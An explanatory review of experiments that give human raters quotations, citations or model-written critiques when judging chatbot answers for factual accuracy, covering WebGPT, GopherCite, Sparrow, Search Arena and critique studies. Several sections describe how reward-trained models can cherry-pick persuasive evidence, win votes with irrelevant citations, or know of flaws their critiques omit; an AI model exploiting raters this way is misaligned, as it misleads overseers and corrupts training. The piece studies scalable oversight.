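# Giving Human Raters Evidence or Model Critiques When They Judge Factual Accuracy

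## How factual accuracy is rated and how an aid is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers that can contain factual errors. The companies that build these models and the researchers who study them recruit people, called raters, to judge the answers. Many papers call them "annotators" or "labelers" instead. Some raters are crowd workers hired online by the hour, some work for professional annotation firms, and some are specialists in the subject.

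Raters miss a lot of errors. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to help them by showing them search results, quotations from sources, a critique written by a model, or the model's own opinion on whether the claim is true. An aid is anything of this sort shown to a rater beyond the question and the answer. It is hard to tell whether an aid works, because the same aid can lead raters to catch more errors and also to object to more accurate statements.

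### The rater's job

Developers use ratings mainly to train models and to evaluate them. In training, they adjust a model toward the kinds of answer that people rated well, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where human judgments supply the reward. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that if the raters are unreliable, training can reward answers that only look good. In evaluation, developers use ratings to compare models. Even when an AI system does this rating, they still need people to train and check it.

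Checking claims by hand is slow. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators in Japan check the claims in 170 chatbot answers to questions about misleading social media posts. An average answer contained 11.3 claims. Each judgment took about three minutes, and a claim checked by all three people cost about $7.50. An average answer therefore took each annotator about 34 minutes and cost roughly $85 for all three. The annotators didn't have to search for evidence, because the researchers gave them up to ten preselected web pages for each claim, but these pages failed to settle 29% of the claims. The answers came from older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their error rate is out of date, but there is less reason to think that checking a claim has become quicker.

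Crowd workers who do their own searching work at a similar pace. In a study by Jain and colleagues, the workers checked about 25 sentences an hour and, without help, chose the right label 75.1% of the time.

Raters' knowledge of the subject also limits how well they can judge accuracy. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), ten volunteers with degrees in the relevant field judged scientific claims, using a survey paper and search snippets provided with each claim. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists and hid claims with known answers among the real ones to measure how accurate even experts are without help.

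Scoring a rater requires a correct answer fixed in advance, called the gold label. Jain and colleagues used the majority view of three raters with special training in fact-checking. *DeepFact* instead planted errors by altering authentic sentences to contain a known kind of mistake, such as a misattributed citation or an overgeneralization. The majority of trained raters can be wrong, and a rater whom an aid has led to the right answer is then marked wrong. A planted error is certainly an error, but it may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make on their own.

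### True, or supported by a source

"Is this claim true?" and "does this source support it?" are different questions, and raters get asked both.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test the second in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. Suppose an encyclopedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, though it takes a little arithmetic. The test does not depend on whether the paragraph is correct. If the encyclopedia had misprinted the birth year, a statement derived from the misprint would still pass. A true statement fails if the source leaves the fact out. Rashkin and colleagues state explicitly that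 they do not measure factuality, which would also require judging the quality of the source.

In practice, studies often merge the question of whether a claim is supported with the question of whether it is true. Niwa and colleagues let annotators use only web domains that an outside institution had vetted, and set a date as of which each claim had to be true, so that "supported" could reasonably stand in for "true". Jain and colleagues offered raters the options "unsupported" and "disputed" but counted both as "inaccurate" in the analysis.

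A well-chosen quotation makes it easy for a rater to judge whether a source supports a claim. It helps much less in judging whether the claim is true, which also depends on how good the source is and what other sources contain. A rater who is shown a quotation may well end up judging support instead of truth.

### Kinds of aid

Aids differ in how much of the thinking they leave to the rater. The table below orders them from least to most conclusive, using the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C as an example. Most entries are based on a sample output that Jain and colleagues give for their fact-checking model, but the critique is invented.

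| Aid | What the rater sees | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Queries such as "recommended daily value of vitamin c", with links and snippets | Find the relevant pages, read them, decide |
| Selected quotes | Adults need 40 mg a day; raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g | Judge the sources, compare the figures, decide |
| Critique | "Good source" is vague, since the sentence gives no portion size | Decide whether the objection holds and whether it matters |
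| Explanation | 100 g supplies more than an adult's daily need, so the claim holds | Check the argument |
| Verdict | "Accurate" | Accept or overrule |
| Verdict with confidence | "Accurate", confidence "high (95%)" | The same, with a hint about when to be careful |

Retrieved evidence consists of search results and quotes, which are material from sources with no conclusion drawn by a model. It isn't perfectly neutral, because some system chose what to show. A critique fits awkwardly in the middle of the order because it doesn't label the whole answer, but it lists supposed faults and so pushes raters toward judging the answer inaccurate. An explanation can argue for or against the answer's accuracy. Experimenters also often combine several aids on one screen, which makes it harder to know which one affected the ratings.

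Unaided rating is exhausting and inconsistent, which is a reason to give raters more help, but that help can lead to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes both problems: people who review a machine's verdict tend to rubber-stamp it, while people who grade from scratch get tired, overlook details and shift their standards as they go. Dietz, who wrote the paper, proposes having people specify what information matters before any model makes a suggestion. Most experiments on aids instead show the aid while the rater decides, so they need measures that can detect rubber-stamping.

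### Errors caught and false alarms

Suppose raters either flag an answer as containing an error or pass it. Two rates then describe how they did:

error detection rate H = errors flagged / all answers with errors

false-alarm rate F = correct answers flagged / all correct answers

Accuracy is the share of all answers that they label correctly. If b is the share of answers that contain an error, then

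accuracy = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

Here is an invented example. Of 100 answers, 30 contain an error. One group of raters works unaided and another gets an aid.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 30 answers with errors | 15 | 24 |
| Flagged, of 70 correct answers | 7 | 21 |
| Error detection rate H | 50% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate F | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 73% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.28 | 1.37 |
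| Criterion c | 0.64 | −0.16 |

Detection rose from 50% to 80% while accuracy fell by five points, so a supporter and a critic of the aid could each cite a correct figure. Neither figure shows whether the aid made raters better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, was built for this problem. It treats each answer as producing some level of suspicion in the rater. Answers with errors produce more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, H and F are enough to work out two separate quantities:

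sensitivity d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.1) is −1.28 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, so it measures how different flawed and sound answers look to the rater. The criterion is where the rater draws the line. A positive c means reluctance to object, and a negative c means readiness to object. (The function has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers nudge such extreme rates slightly inward first.)

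In the invented example, d' barely rose, from 1.28 to 1.37, while c fell from 0.64 to −0.16, so the aid mainly made raters readier to object. If unaided raters had simply been more suspicious, with d' still at 1.28 and a false-alarm rate of 30%, they would have caught about 23 of the 30 errors, compared with 24 with the aid.

The aid can still be useful. If 70 of the 100 answers had contained errors and the two rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen from 62% to 77%. An accuracy figure therefore depends on how many answers with errors the experimenter put in the test set. It also counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, which may not suit the intended use. For example, missing a dosage error in a medical answer can do far more harm than taking an unnecessary second look.

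The false alarm rate can change greatly while the detection rate stays almost the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, and varied how much detail each recommendation gave about how it had been checked. The models caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors throughout, but the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with the least detailed descriptions and 96% with the most detailed. Because the judges were models, the result is not evidence about people. The approach can still be used with people, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats human monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task.

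The meaning of "false alarm" depends on what counts as the signal. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, the signal is true information, so a false alarm means believing something false. When the task is to find errors, an error is the signal, and a false alarm is an objection to something correct.

### When the aid is right and when it is wrong

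The rates so far do not separate the cases where an aid helped from those where it misled. For that, researchers split the test items by whether the aid was right. If p is how often that happens, then

aided accuracy = p × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

The effect of an aid on raters' accuracy depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose raters working alone are 75% accurate, both on items where the aid would be right and on items where it would be wrong. With the aid, they are 90% accurate where it is right and 40% accurate where it is wrong. If the aid is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy is 85%. If it is right 60% of the time, the same raters behaving in the same way are 70% accurate, which is worse than with no aid. In this example, the aid improves overall accuracy only if it is right more than 70% of the time. An aid can therefore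 look excellent or harmful depending on how hard the questions were for the model behind it, and a result from one model and question set may not hold for another.

The split also gives a usable definition of misplaced trust. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as aided raters doing worse than unaided raters on items where the aid is wrong. They define under-reliance as how often aided raters still answer wrongly on items where the aid is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance more simply as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

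The comparison with unaided raters matters because some people would have made the same mistake without the aid. If 40% of raters get an item wrong when shown a misleading verdict, and 40% get it wrong without one, the verdict did no measurable harm. This definition of under-reliance doesn't include such a comparison, so nearly every aid will show some under-reliance.

The split is less clear for retrieved evidence, because a list of quotes contains no verdict that could be right or wrong. Jain and colleagues based the split on the verdict their model had reached from the same search, whether or not raters saw that verdict. They acknowledge that the quotes may be good even where the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

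Comparing groups still leaves open what any one person did. A rater who gives the same answer as the aid may have followed it or may have thought so all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording an answer before the advice appears and another one after. They then compute two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person starts wrong, the AI is right and the person switches / all cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right

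relative self-reliance = cases where the person starts right, the AI is wrong and the person holds firm / all cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong

On a yes-or-no question, someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A person has to be able to tell good advice from bad to score high on both.

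Their experiment had 199 usable participants sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with reviews chosen so that the advice was wrong half the time. With the advice alone, people switched their answer in 30% of the cases where they should have, and kept it in 72% of the cases where they should have. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the prediction, they switched correctly in 39% of cases and kept their answer correctly in 69%. The rise in correct switching was borderline significant, and the drop in correctly kept answers was within the noise. The highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice. Final accuracy was only 56%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

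Cruder measures are also common. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same two ratios alongside a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. This fraction is easy to collect because it needs no gold label, but without one it doesn't show whether the system corrected or misled the person.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice may itself change what they do. Earlier research reviewed by Jain and colleagues found that committing to an answer first can reduce over-reliance. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. The two-step design could therefore understate how much people defer in ordinary work, where they see the verdict from the start.

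### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many projects have no gold label, and report how often raters agree with each other instead. Raw agreement is flattering, because two people who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), for example, two annotators sorted 178 faulty comments from scientific peer reviews by whether the fault was one of fact, one of judgment, or unclear. They agreed on 140 (79%). Chance alone would have produced 37% agreement, so kappa is 0.66.

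In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), by contrast, two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to look for fabricated claims in the output of 17 models. Their kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the evidence alone, but comparing a response with a supplied answer leaves much less room for disagreement. If a supplied answer were wrong, though, both annotators would probably make the same mistake, and kappa would stay high.

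The basic problem with using agreement to judge an aid is that the aid can make raters agree more while making them less accurate. Two raters who are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no items, and who make mistakes independently, agree on 62.5% of items. If both copy an aid that is right 70% of the time, they agree on every item and kappa is 1, but their accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

Real annotators shift substantially toward a model's suggestions when they see them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five crowd workers label themes in recorded community conversations. When GPT-4's suggested labels were already highlighted, the share of them that all five workers applied rose from 8% to 38%. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar shift among expert annotators, whose labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time without its suggestions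 and 71.5% with them. Both studies concern theme labeling, where several answers can be defensible. Annotators may copy less when checking facts, because they have firmer grounds for disagreeing with the model.

Labels influenced by an aid can also distort whatever they are used for next. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's output against labels from unaided people, its F1, a standard measure that penalizes both missed labels and wrongly added ones, was 0.47. The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Majority voting doesn't fix this, because it works by canceling out independent mistakes, and raters who copy the same aid make the same mistakes.

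## Quotes gathered by the model being judged

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind built three question-answering systems, WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow, that showed raters quotations from the web alongside each answer so they could check facts without looking anything up. In all three, the model that wrote the answer also helped choose the evidence for it. Their scores are outdated because today's models are far stronger, but AI search tools still choose their own citations.

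### How the quotes reached the raters

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages. Quoting a passage saved it with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotes, and wrote a paragraph-length answer with numbered references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

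A rater then compared two answers to the same question, each with its own quotes, and did not have to do any research. In the full procedure, the rater judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, and gave an overall preference. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For most of the project, though, raters had to assess individual claims in only 10% of comparisons, and in the rest they only had to give the overall preference.

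Training used only that preference, so noticing an unsupported claim affected training only if it changed which answer the rater preferred. A separate model, called a reward model, learned from about 16,000 comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters narrower questions. Their system, GopherCite, passed the user's question straight to Google Search and read the top results. It wrote an answer followed by a single quotation, and the software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters saw two such answers, each with its quotation and the page title but no link. The instructions warned that the answers came from an "untrustworthy"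 model and told raters not to search elsewhere. For each answer, raters had two boxes to tick:

- *Plausible*: the answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
- *Supported*: the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. Raters were to leave this box empty if they knew the answer to be false or needed any further information.

The raters then chose the better answer, and were supposed to prefer one with both ticks to one without both. GopherCite's reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters would choose and whether an answer would get both ticks. Menick and colleagues used its scores to train the system with reinforcement learning, pick the best of many drafts, and make the system reply "I don't know" when the score was low.

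DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, applied the idea to conversation (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The model wrote its own search query, the software cut a passage of up to 500 characters around the search engine's snippet, and the model based its reply on that passage. To collect training data, the researchers showed raters four possible replies, two with a passage and two without. Raters said whether each reply was plausible, meaning that it "could be true". If the reply had a passage, they also said whether the passage convinced them that the reply was correct. If it had none, they said whether facts from the internet could support it. Then they picked the best reply.

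One reward model was trained on these choices, and another predicted whether Sparrow had broken its rules of conduct. The final system drafted eight replies, four of them with evidence, and used both models to pick one, so the ratings also influenced whether the user saw any evidence.

### What the scores measured

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average, even with quotes supplied. Two raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other had a clear preference. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. Guessing would give roughly 50%. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make ratings more consistent, because it is easier to write clear rules for judging whether a source supports a claim than for judging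 whether the claim is true. That seems likely, but they give no agreement figure for raters working without references.

GopherCite's answers were both supported and plausible 80% of the time on a set of short factual questions and 67% of the time on ELI5 questions. When it declined the 30% of questions where its score was lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. Crowd workers had to match the researchers' ratings at least 85% of the time before they could supply training data, and only 24 of 100 candidates did so in the first round. For Sparrow, raters found 78% of the replies that came with evidence supported and plausible, compared with 61% for a version that always searched but had no such training.

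The three studies show that a company can train a model on ratings made with quotes. None of them had the same raters judge the same answers with and without the quotes, so they don't show how much the quotes improved anyone's judgment. The main evaluations also had no gold labels, so readers can't calculate an error detection rate or a false-alarm rate from them.

Nakano and colleagues removed the references in one evaluation, where raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But they also hired new raters, gave them much shorter instructions, told them to check facts with a search engine, and changed the competing answers, so we can't use the gap between 56% and 69% to tell how the quotes affected raters.

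The most informative numbers on quotes come from GopherCite's baselines. Menick and colleagues paired correct answers from an existing dataset with Wikipedia quotations of varying quality.

| Quotation shown with the correct answer | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| Passage that a human annotator had chosen | 83.5% |
| Sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
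| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answers were the same throughout, so raters were clearly reading the quotes rather than simply approving whatever they knew to be right. But because every answer was correct, the comparison can't show whether a good quote helps people catch a wrong answer. If "supported" ratings were treated as accuracy ratings, every rejection in the table would be a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate would be 16.5% even with the human-chosen passages.

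### When the model picks its own evidence

A rater who sees one quotation cannot see the pages that contradict it. Training makes this worse, because a convincing passage raises the answer's expected score and a passage that casts doubt on the answer lowers it. Even without any intention to mislead, a system that writes 64 answers with different references and keeps the one raters would probably like best will tend to keep persuasive references, whether or not they are representative. Nakano and colleagues say that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick, and they expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more contested questions.

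The systems differed in how much control the model had over its evidence. GopherCite wrote its answer first and then produced a quotation to go with it, so the quotation might have little to do with why the model gave that answer. Menick and colleagues do not claim otherwise. WebGPT gathered quotes before answering, but it decided which pages to open and which passages to save. Sparrow had less control over the wording of its evidence because the software cut the passage automatically, but it still wrote the search query, and the reward models chose among the results.

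GopherCite's word-for-word matching stopped the model from inventing quotations, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Like the raters, GopherCite's reward model received only the chosen quotation, without the rest of the page, so it could not penalize a passage taken out of context.

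None of the studies counted how often a model passed over contrary evidence. In a small related test, Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, wording each question in a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming way. WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed the false belief, although they call this only suggestive because the test had just 60 questions. On another question, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

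Both teams suggest training a model to also look for evidence against the answer. Another option is to retrieve passages independently of the answer, so that the model being judged doesn't choose them.

### Supported by a quote and still false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to trip up people who hold common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% supported and plausible. In a separate task, raters saw the same answers without quotations but with lists of trusted correct answers and typical wrong ones, and judged only 22.4% truthful.

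At least 37% of the answers must therefore have passed the check against the quotation but been rated untruthful. If the truthfulness ratings are correct, raters with quotations flagged at most 52% of the untruthful answers. That detection rate is poor, but the questions were chosen to be difficult.

For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentions the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported.

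The raters' written comments suggest that they could see such claims weren't literally true, but ticked "supported" because the quotation did, in a sense, back the answer. The instructions said not to tick the box for an answer they knew to be false, but their training examples included no cases like these. Clearer instructions might prevent some of these ratings.

The other cause, which is harder to fix, is that some true answers are rarely written down. Few people write that Red Bull does not make wings grow, for example, so a model that must quote something has nothing to quote for that answer. When a misconception is popular enough, there are pages debunking it, and GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain. But where there is no such page, rewarding quotable answers pushes the model toward a false answer with a quote over a true one without. The underlying model,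 Gopher, was truthful more often when it answered without quotes (31.0%), though it also gave more evasive answers.

WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA. Raters judged 75% of its answers true, and all its versions beat the plain GPT-3 models. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to reliable sources, which Bing's filtering favored and they instructed raters to look for. GopherCite had no safeguard against unreliable sources, and one version of its instructions told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. So answers that quote sources can be more truthful, but this depends a lot on whether anyone judges the sources.

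The obvious remedy is to ask about support and truth separately. Glaese and colleagues did so in a check of 100 Sparrow conversations. Some of the authors first rated each reply against outside sources, ignoring Sparrow's evidence, and then rated the evidence. They judged about 80% of the replies true or mostly true. The citation-checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-written research reports, require one label for whether the cited source supports a claim and another for whether all the available evidence does. Extra sources may not "repair" a bad citation.

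### Do citations win votes by themselves?

Some raters may not read the quotes and simply prefer an answer that looks well sourced. Glaese and colleagues had a similar concern when they evaluated Sparrow. They used three-way comparisons because they feared that raters given only two options would default to the one with evidence, or the one without, and not look carefully.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks through a public website where people asked anything they liked, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems, and voted for one. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how strongly each feature of an answer is associated with winning, with a coefficient of zero meaning no association. The coefficient for the number of cited sources was 0.209, which corresponds to a shift from an even contest to roughly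 55 to 45 for each unit of the standardized difference between the answers. The coefficient for length was 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim showed no significant effect.

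These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with many citations may also rest on a more thorough search. One system won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved more material and 57.6% when it retrieved less, and systems that retrieved more also cited more. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) confirms the link between citation count and votes across its full dataset, but the link is no longer significant when both answers cite at least one news source. Unlike paid raters, the voters were members of the public with no duty to check anything.

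An experiment gives stronger evidence that citations themselves affect trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they checked the citations. But they chose whether to check, so those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

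Specialists seem less influenced by the number of citations, though the evidence conflicts. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that voters consistently favored scientific answers with more citations, even when the answers barely discussed them. In *SciArena* (2025), where the voters were researchers, citation count influenced votes less than in Search Arena, and voters favored answers whose citations supported the text.

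*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. Answers whose citations were spread over a wider range of sources were slightly more likely to win, by 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation. Answers with more citations in total were less likely to win, by 3.5 points. The Search Arena result pointed the other way, but Miroyan and colleagues counted how many sources an answer cited. In this analysis, which holds the range of sources fixed, extra citations are largely repeat citations of the same sources.

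Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators. Answers in this set also lost about 10 points per standard deviation for mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, which a rater can spot without opening any sources. The annotators in both datasets had access to the cited papers, but it's unclear from the votes how often they read them.

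## Model-written critiques of summaries and climate answers

A quotation shows raters what a source contains, but they still have to notice where the answer departs from it. A critique points out a supposed error for them. OpenAI tested critiques of summaries in 2022, and Google tested critiques of answers about climate change in 2023. In both studies, raters reported many more faults when they saw critiques. Neither study measured a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra faults were real.

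### Training a critic by imitation

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news). Judging these summaries differs from fact-checking because the text contains everything a rater needs, and because a summary can be faulty just for leaving something out.

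The critic learned by imitating people. Hired raters first wrote questions and summaries, and OpenAI trained a language model in the style of GPT-3 to produce similar ones. The raters then criticized this model's summaries, with one fault per critique, and OpenAI trained a new model on those critiques too. In a third round, the raters judged whether the new model's critiques were valid and helpful. The training data for these summaries came to about 6,200 summaries, 15,300 critiques and 41,700 judgments of critiques. (OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT with human feedback instead, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes.)

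A single model learned to write summaries, estimate the probability that a summary has a flaw, describe flaws, and predict whether people would find a given critique helpful. The critic was therefore no more capable than the summarizer, and Saunders and colleagues expected it to have whatever information the summarizer had about a summary's mistakes.

### Eight critiques or none

In the main experiment, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary, gave each fault a severity, and rated the summary from 1 to 7. Unaided raters did this alone, while aided raters also saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. Aided raters could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it. The model had to produce critiques even when a summary was perfect, so aided raters always had critiques available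 to copy.

The summaries came from the model, a person writing honestly, and the same person trying to mislead. In each misleading summary, the writer planted a serious flaw that was hard to spot and wrote down what it was. Saunders and colleagues could later ask the writer whether a rater's list included the planted flaw, which gave them something close to a gold label.

Raters who saw model-written critiques listed about 50% more faults. On the misleading summaries, they listed an average of 0.96 valid critiques per summary, compared with 0.62 without the aid, or only about one extra for every three summaries. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, so even with critiques they missed more than half of the planted flaws. Each percentage has a standard error of five points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The paper and OpenAI's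 *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) both report this gain, which the paper describes as 50%, though going from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds.

In one published sample, a model's critique helped a rater catch an error in a misleading summary. The original text said the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs include preventing offenses by the police and ministry staff, but the summary changed "police" to "judges". The unaided rater complained about two omissions and missed the swap. The aided rater used the model's critique that the ministry is not responsible for offenses by judges.

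Most of the extra faults people found were minor ones or omissions, though they also found modestly more inaccuracies. The 50% figure is therefore too broad a measure of whether critiques help people catch false statements. The planted flaws are only a partial substitute, because some of them were omissions too.

### Finding faults or approving them

Aided raters took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many from the model as unaided raters found in total. If aided raters listed 50% more critiques overall than unaided raters, they must have written only about half as many of their own.

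There are two possible reasons. The model may have pointed out faults that the raters would have found anyway, which left them less to add, or the raters may have searched less once they had a list to work through. The totals fit both explanations, but the second is more worrying, because raters who stop searching will miss whatever the critic misses. In another sample, an unaided rater objected that the summary said the narrator walked to a golf cart, when in the story the narrator runs. The aided rater listed only the model's complaint about unnecessary information. A single case proves little, but the experiment could have tested whether aided raters searched less by comparing how often the two groups found planted flaws that none of the eight critiques mentioned.

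The time that raters spent doesn't settle it either. An earlier trial with the same kind of task gave these averages:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Faults listed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.8 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.3 | 1.31 |

Raters given eight critiques found 77% more faults than unaided raters in the same six minutes, but all the raters set their own pace and were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. Aided raters also had to read the critiques in that time, so they presumably spent less of it on the text. Unaided raters could stop when they felt finished, and they might have found more faults if made to continue.

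In the main experiment, aided raters took slightly longer. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to the extra writing, since the difference disappears after adjusting for the number of faults found. That adjustment is weak evidence, because the aid also changed the number of faults found. A better test would give both groups the same amount of time.

### Invalid critiques and lower ratings

Raters who see eight model-written critiques may accept some that aren't valid. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge every fault that raters listed. The writers considered 71% of the faults valid when raters had seen the model's critiques and 73% when they hadn't, so seeing the critiques did not appreciably lower the quality of the lists.

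The lists were longer, however, so a steady share means more invalid critiques. The valid counts and these shares imply roughly 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without the aid and 0.39 with it, a rise of about 70%. Invalid critiques rose more than valid ones in relative terms, but less in absolute terms (0.16 against 0.34). Whether the extra valid critiques are worth the extra invalid ones depends on how much harm an invalid critique does.

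These results don't give a false-alarm rate, because every misleading summary had a flaw and the other summaries had no gold label. On summaries written by the model, unaided raters found at least one fault in 54% of them and aided raters in 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 with assistance. Aided raters may have been better at seeing real faults, more willing to object, or both.

In one sample, an honest summary said that two coworkers worked at a "court" when the story takes place at a golf course. The unaided rater gave it 7 out of 7, while the aided rater accepted the model's correction and gave it 5. Another honest summary called asynchronous programming one of the methods Python uses to run several tasks at once. It also got a 7 from an unaided rater and a 5 from an aided one, who had accepted the critique that the summary should explain how the method works. Saunders and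 colleagues acknowledge that some of the faults aided raters listed were unimportant or nitpicky.

The experiment can't show whether the critiques made raters agree more, because only one person rated each summary in each condition. When raters compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, the same as when they compared whole answers. They therefore judged critiques no more consistently than summaries, although people who propose such aids hope that critiques will be easier to judge.

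In one of two smaller experiments, run before the researchers settled on lists of faults, raters chose the better of two answers, which is the judgment that preference training usually relies on. The researchers treated the combined view of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate. The improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, though raters did get faster. In the other smaller experiment, the model added supporting quotes to its critiques, with buttons that scrolled to them in the text. The quotes didn't help raters find more faults, but they saved a little under a minute. Highlighting words that the critique and the text had in common saved almost as much time.

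These results come from models that are now several generations old and from a task that OpenAI describes as not difficult for people. Better critics should find more of the planted flaws. But this critic had only learned to imitate the raters' own critiques, so it was unlikely to write false critiques more persuasive than a person's. A critic trained to win raters' approval could learn to write more persuasive ones.

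### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

Saunders and colleagues found that their model was better at detecting that a summary had a flaw than at describing the flaw. This gives raters who see model critiques a reason not to take the absence of a serious critique as a sign that an answer is sound.

To measure this, they had the model write two summaries for the same question and picked one in two different ways:

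- The first method used the model's own estimate of the probability that each summary had a flaw, and kept the one with the lower estimate.
- The second had the model write a critique of each summary. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the summary with the less serious fault won.

People rated the summaries picked by the first method higher than those picked by the second. This suggests that the critiques didn't convey everything behind the model's estimates. If they had, the second method should have done at least as well, especially because a person filters out invalid critiques. The gap was about the same for small and large models, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

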